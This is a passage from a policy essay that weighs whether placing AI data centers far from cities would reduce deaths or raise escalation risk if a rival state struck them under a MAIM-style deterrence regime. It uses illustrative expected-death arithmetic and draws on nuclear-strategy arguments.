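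The result is very different if a strike could cause a general war. Suppose that such a war would kill 20 million people, which is within the Princeton group's range for American deaths in a Soviet counterforce attack, and that a strike has a 10 percent chance of causing it. Then q × W is 2 million, and moving the campus reduces expected deaths by only 0.4 percent. If the move made a strike just 0.4 percent more likely, that benefit would disappear. But if the move also reduced the chance of a general war from 10 percent to 9, a strike could become about 12 percent more likely before the move stopped reducing expected deaths. These probabilities are invented, but with any similar values, the effect of siting on escalation matters far more than the lives it saves near the campus.

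A low casualty estimate could create moral hazard by making it easier for leaders to attack on weak evidence. CNAS, which recommends an exercise on stopping a Chinese AGI project, notes that AGI's arrival might be neither sudden nor observable, so leaders might have only weak evidence that the other side was close. William Foster saw the same moral hazard in the 1970s in the illusion that leaders could control a limited nuclear war.

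Supporters of MAIM can answer that a believable threat is the purpose of the policy. If a government knows that its rival could destroy a remote campus without killing a city's population, it may take the threat seriously and stop its AI project before anyone attacks. Lieber and Press defend low-yield weapons with much the same reasoning. Building in remote places could then make an attack less likely. But this requires the threatened government to understand what would trigger an attack, and Delaney lists the lack of clear red lines as one of the main objections to MAIM.

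A simpler reply is that building in remote places saves lives if an attack comes anyway. Delaney expects countries to take very large risks to preserve their sovereignty, so a government that believed a rival's AI threatened its survival might attack whatever the death toll. Having civilians near the campus would then add deaths without deterring the attack. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires its parties to avoid, as far as feasible, placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas. Using nearby civilians as a deterrent would go against the purpose of that rule.

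This is a convincing reason to keep data centers away from people, especially since a conventional attack is more likely than a nuclear one, but it does not show that a nuclear strike on a remote campus would stay limited. Hu, the retired Chinese journalist who called for retaliation against any American strike on China's data centers, does not make retaliation conditional on the number of deaths. He argues that the United States might risk such an attack if it expected no military response, so he wants China to make retaliation certain. If China's leaders took the same view, a low death toll would do little to prevent escalation. Hu also quotes the American arms analyst William Hartung, who called a strike on Chinese data centers extremely reckless because it could start a war between two nuclear powers.
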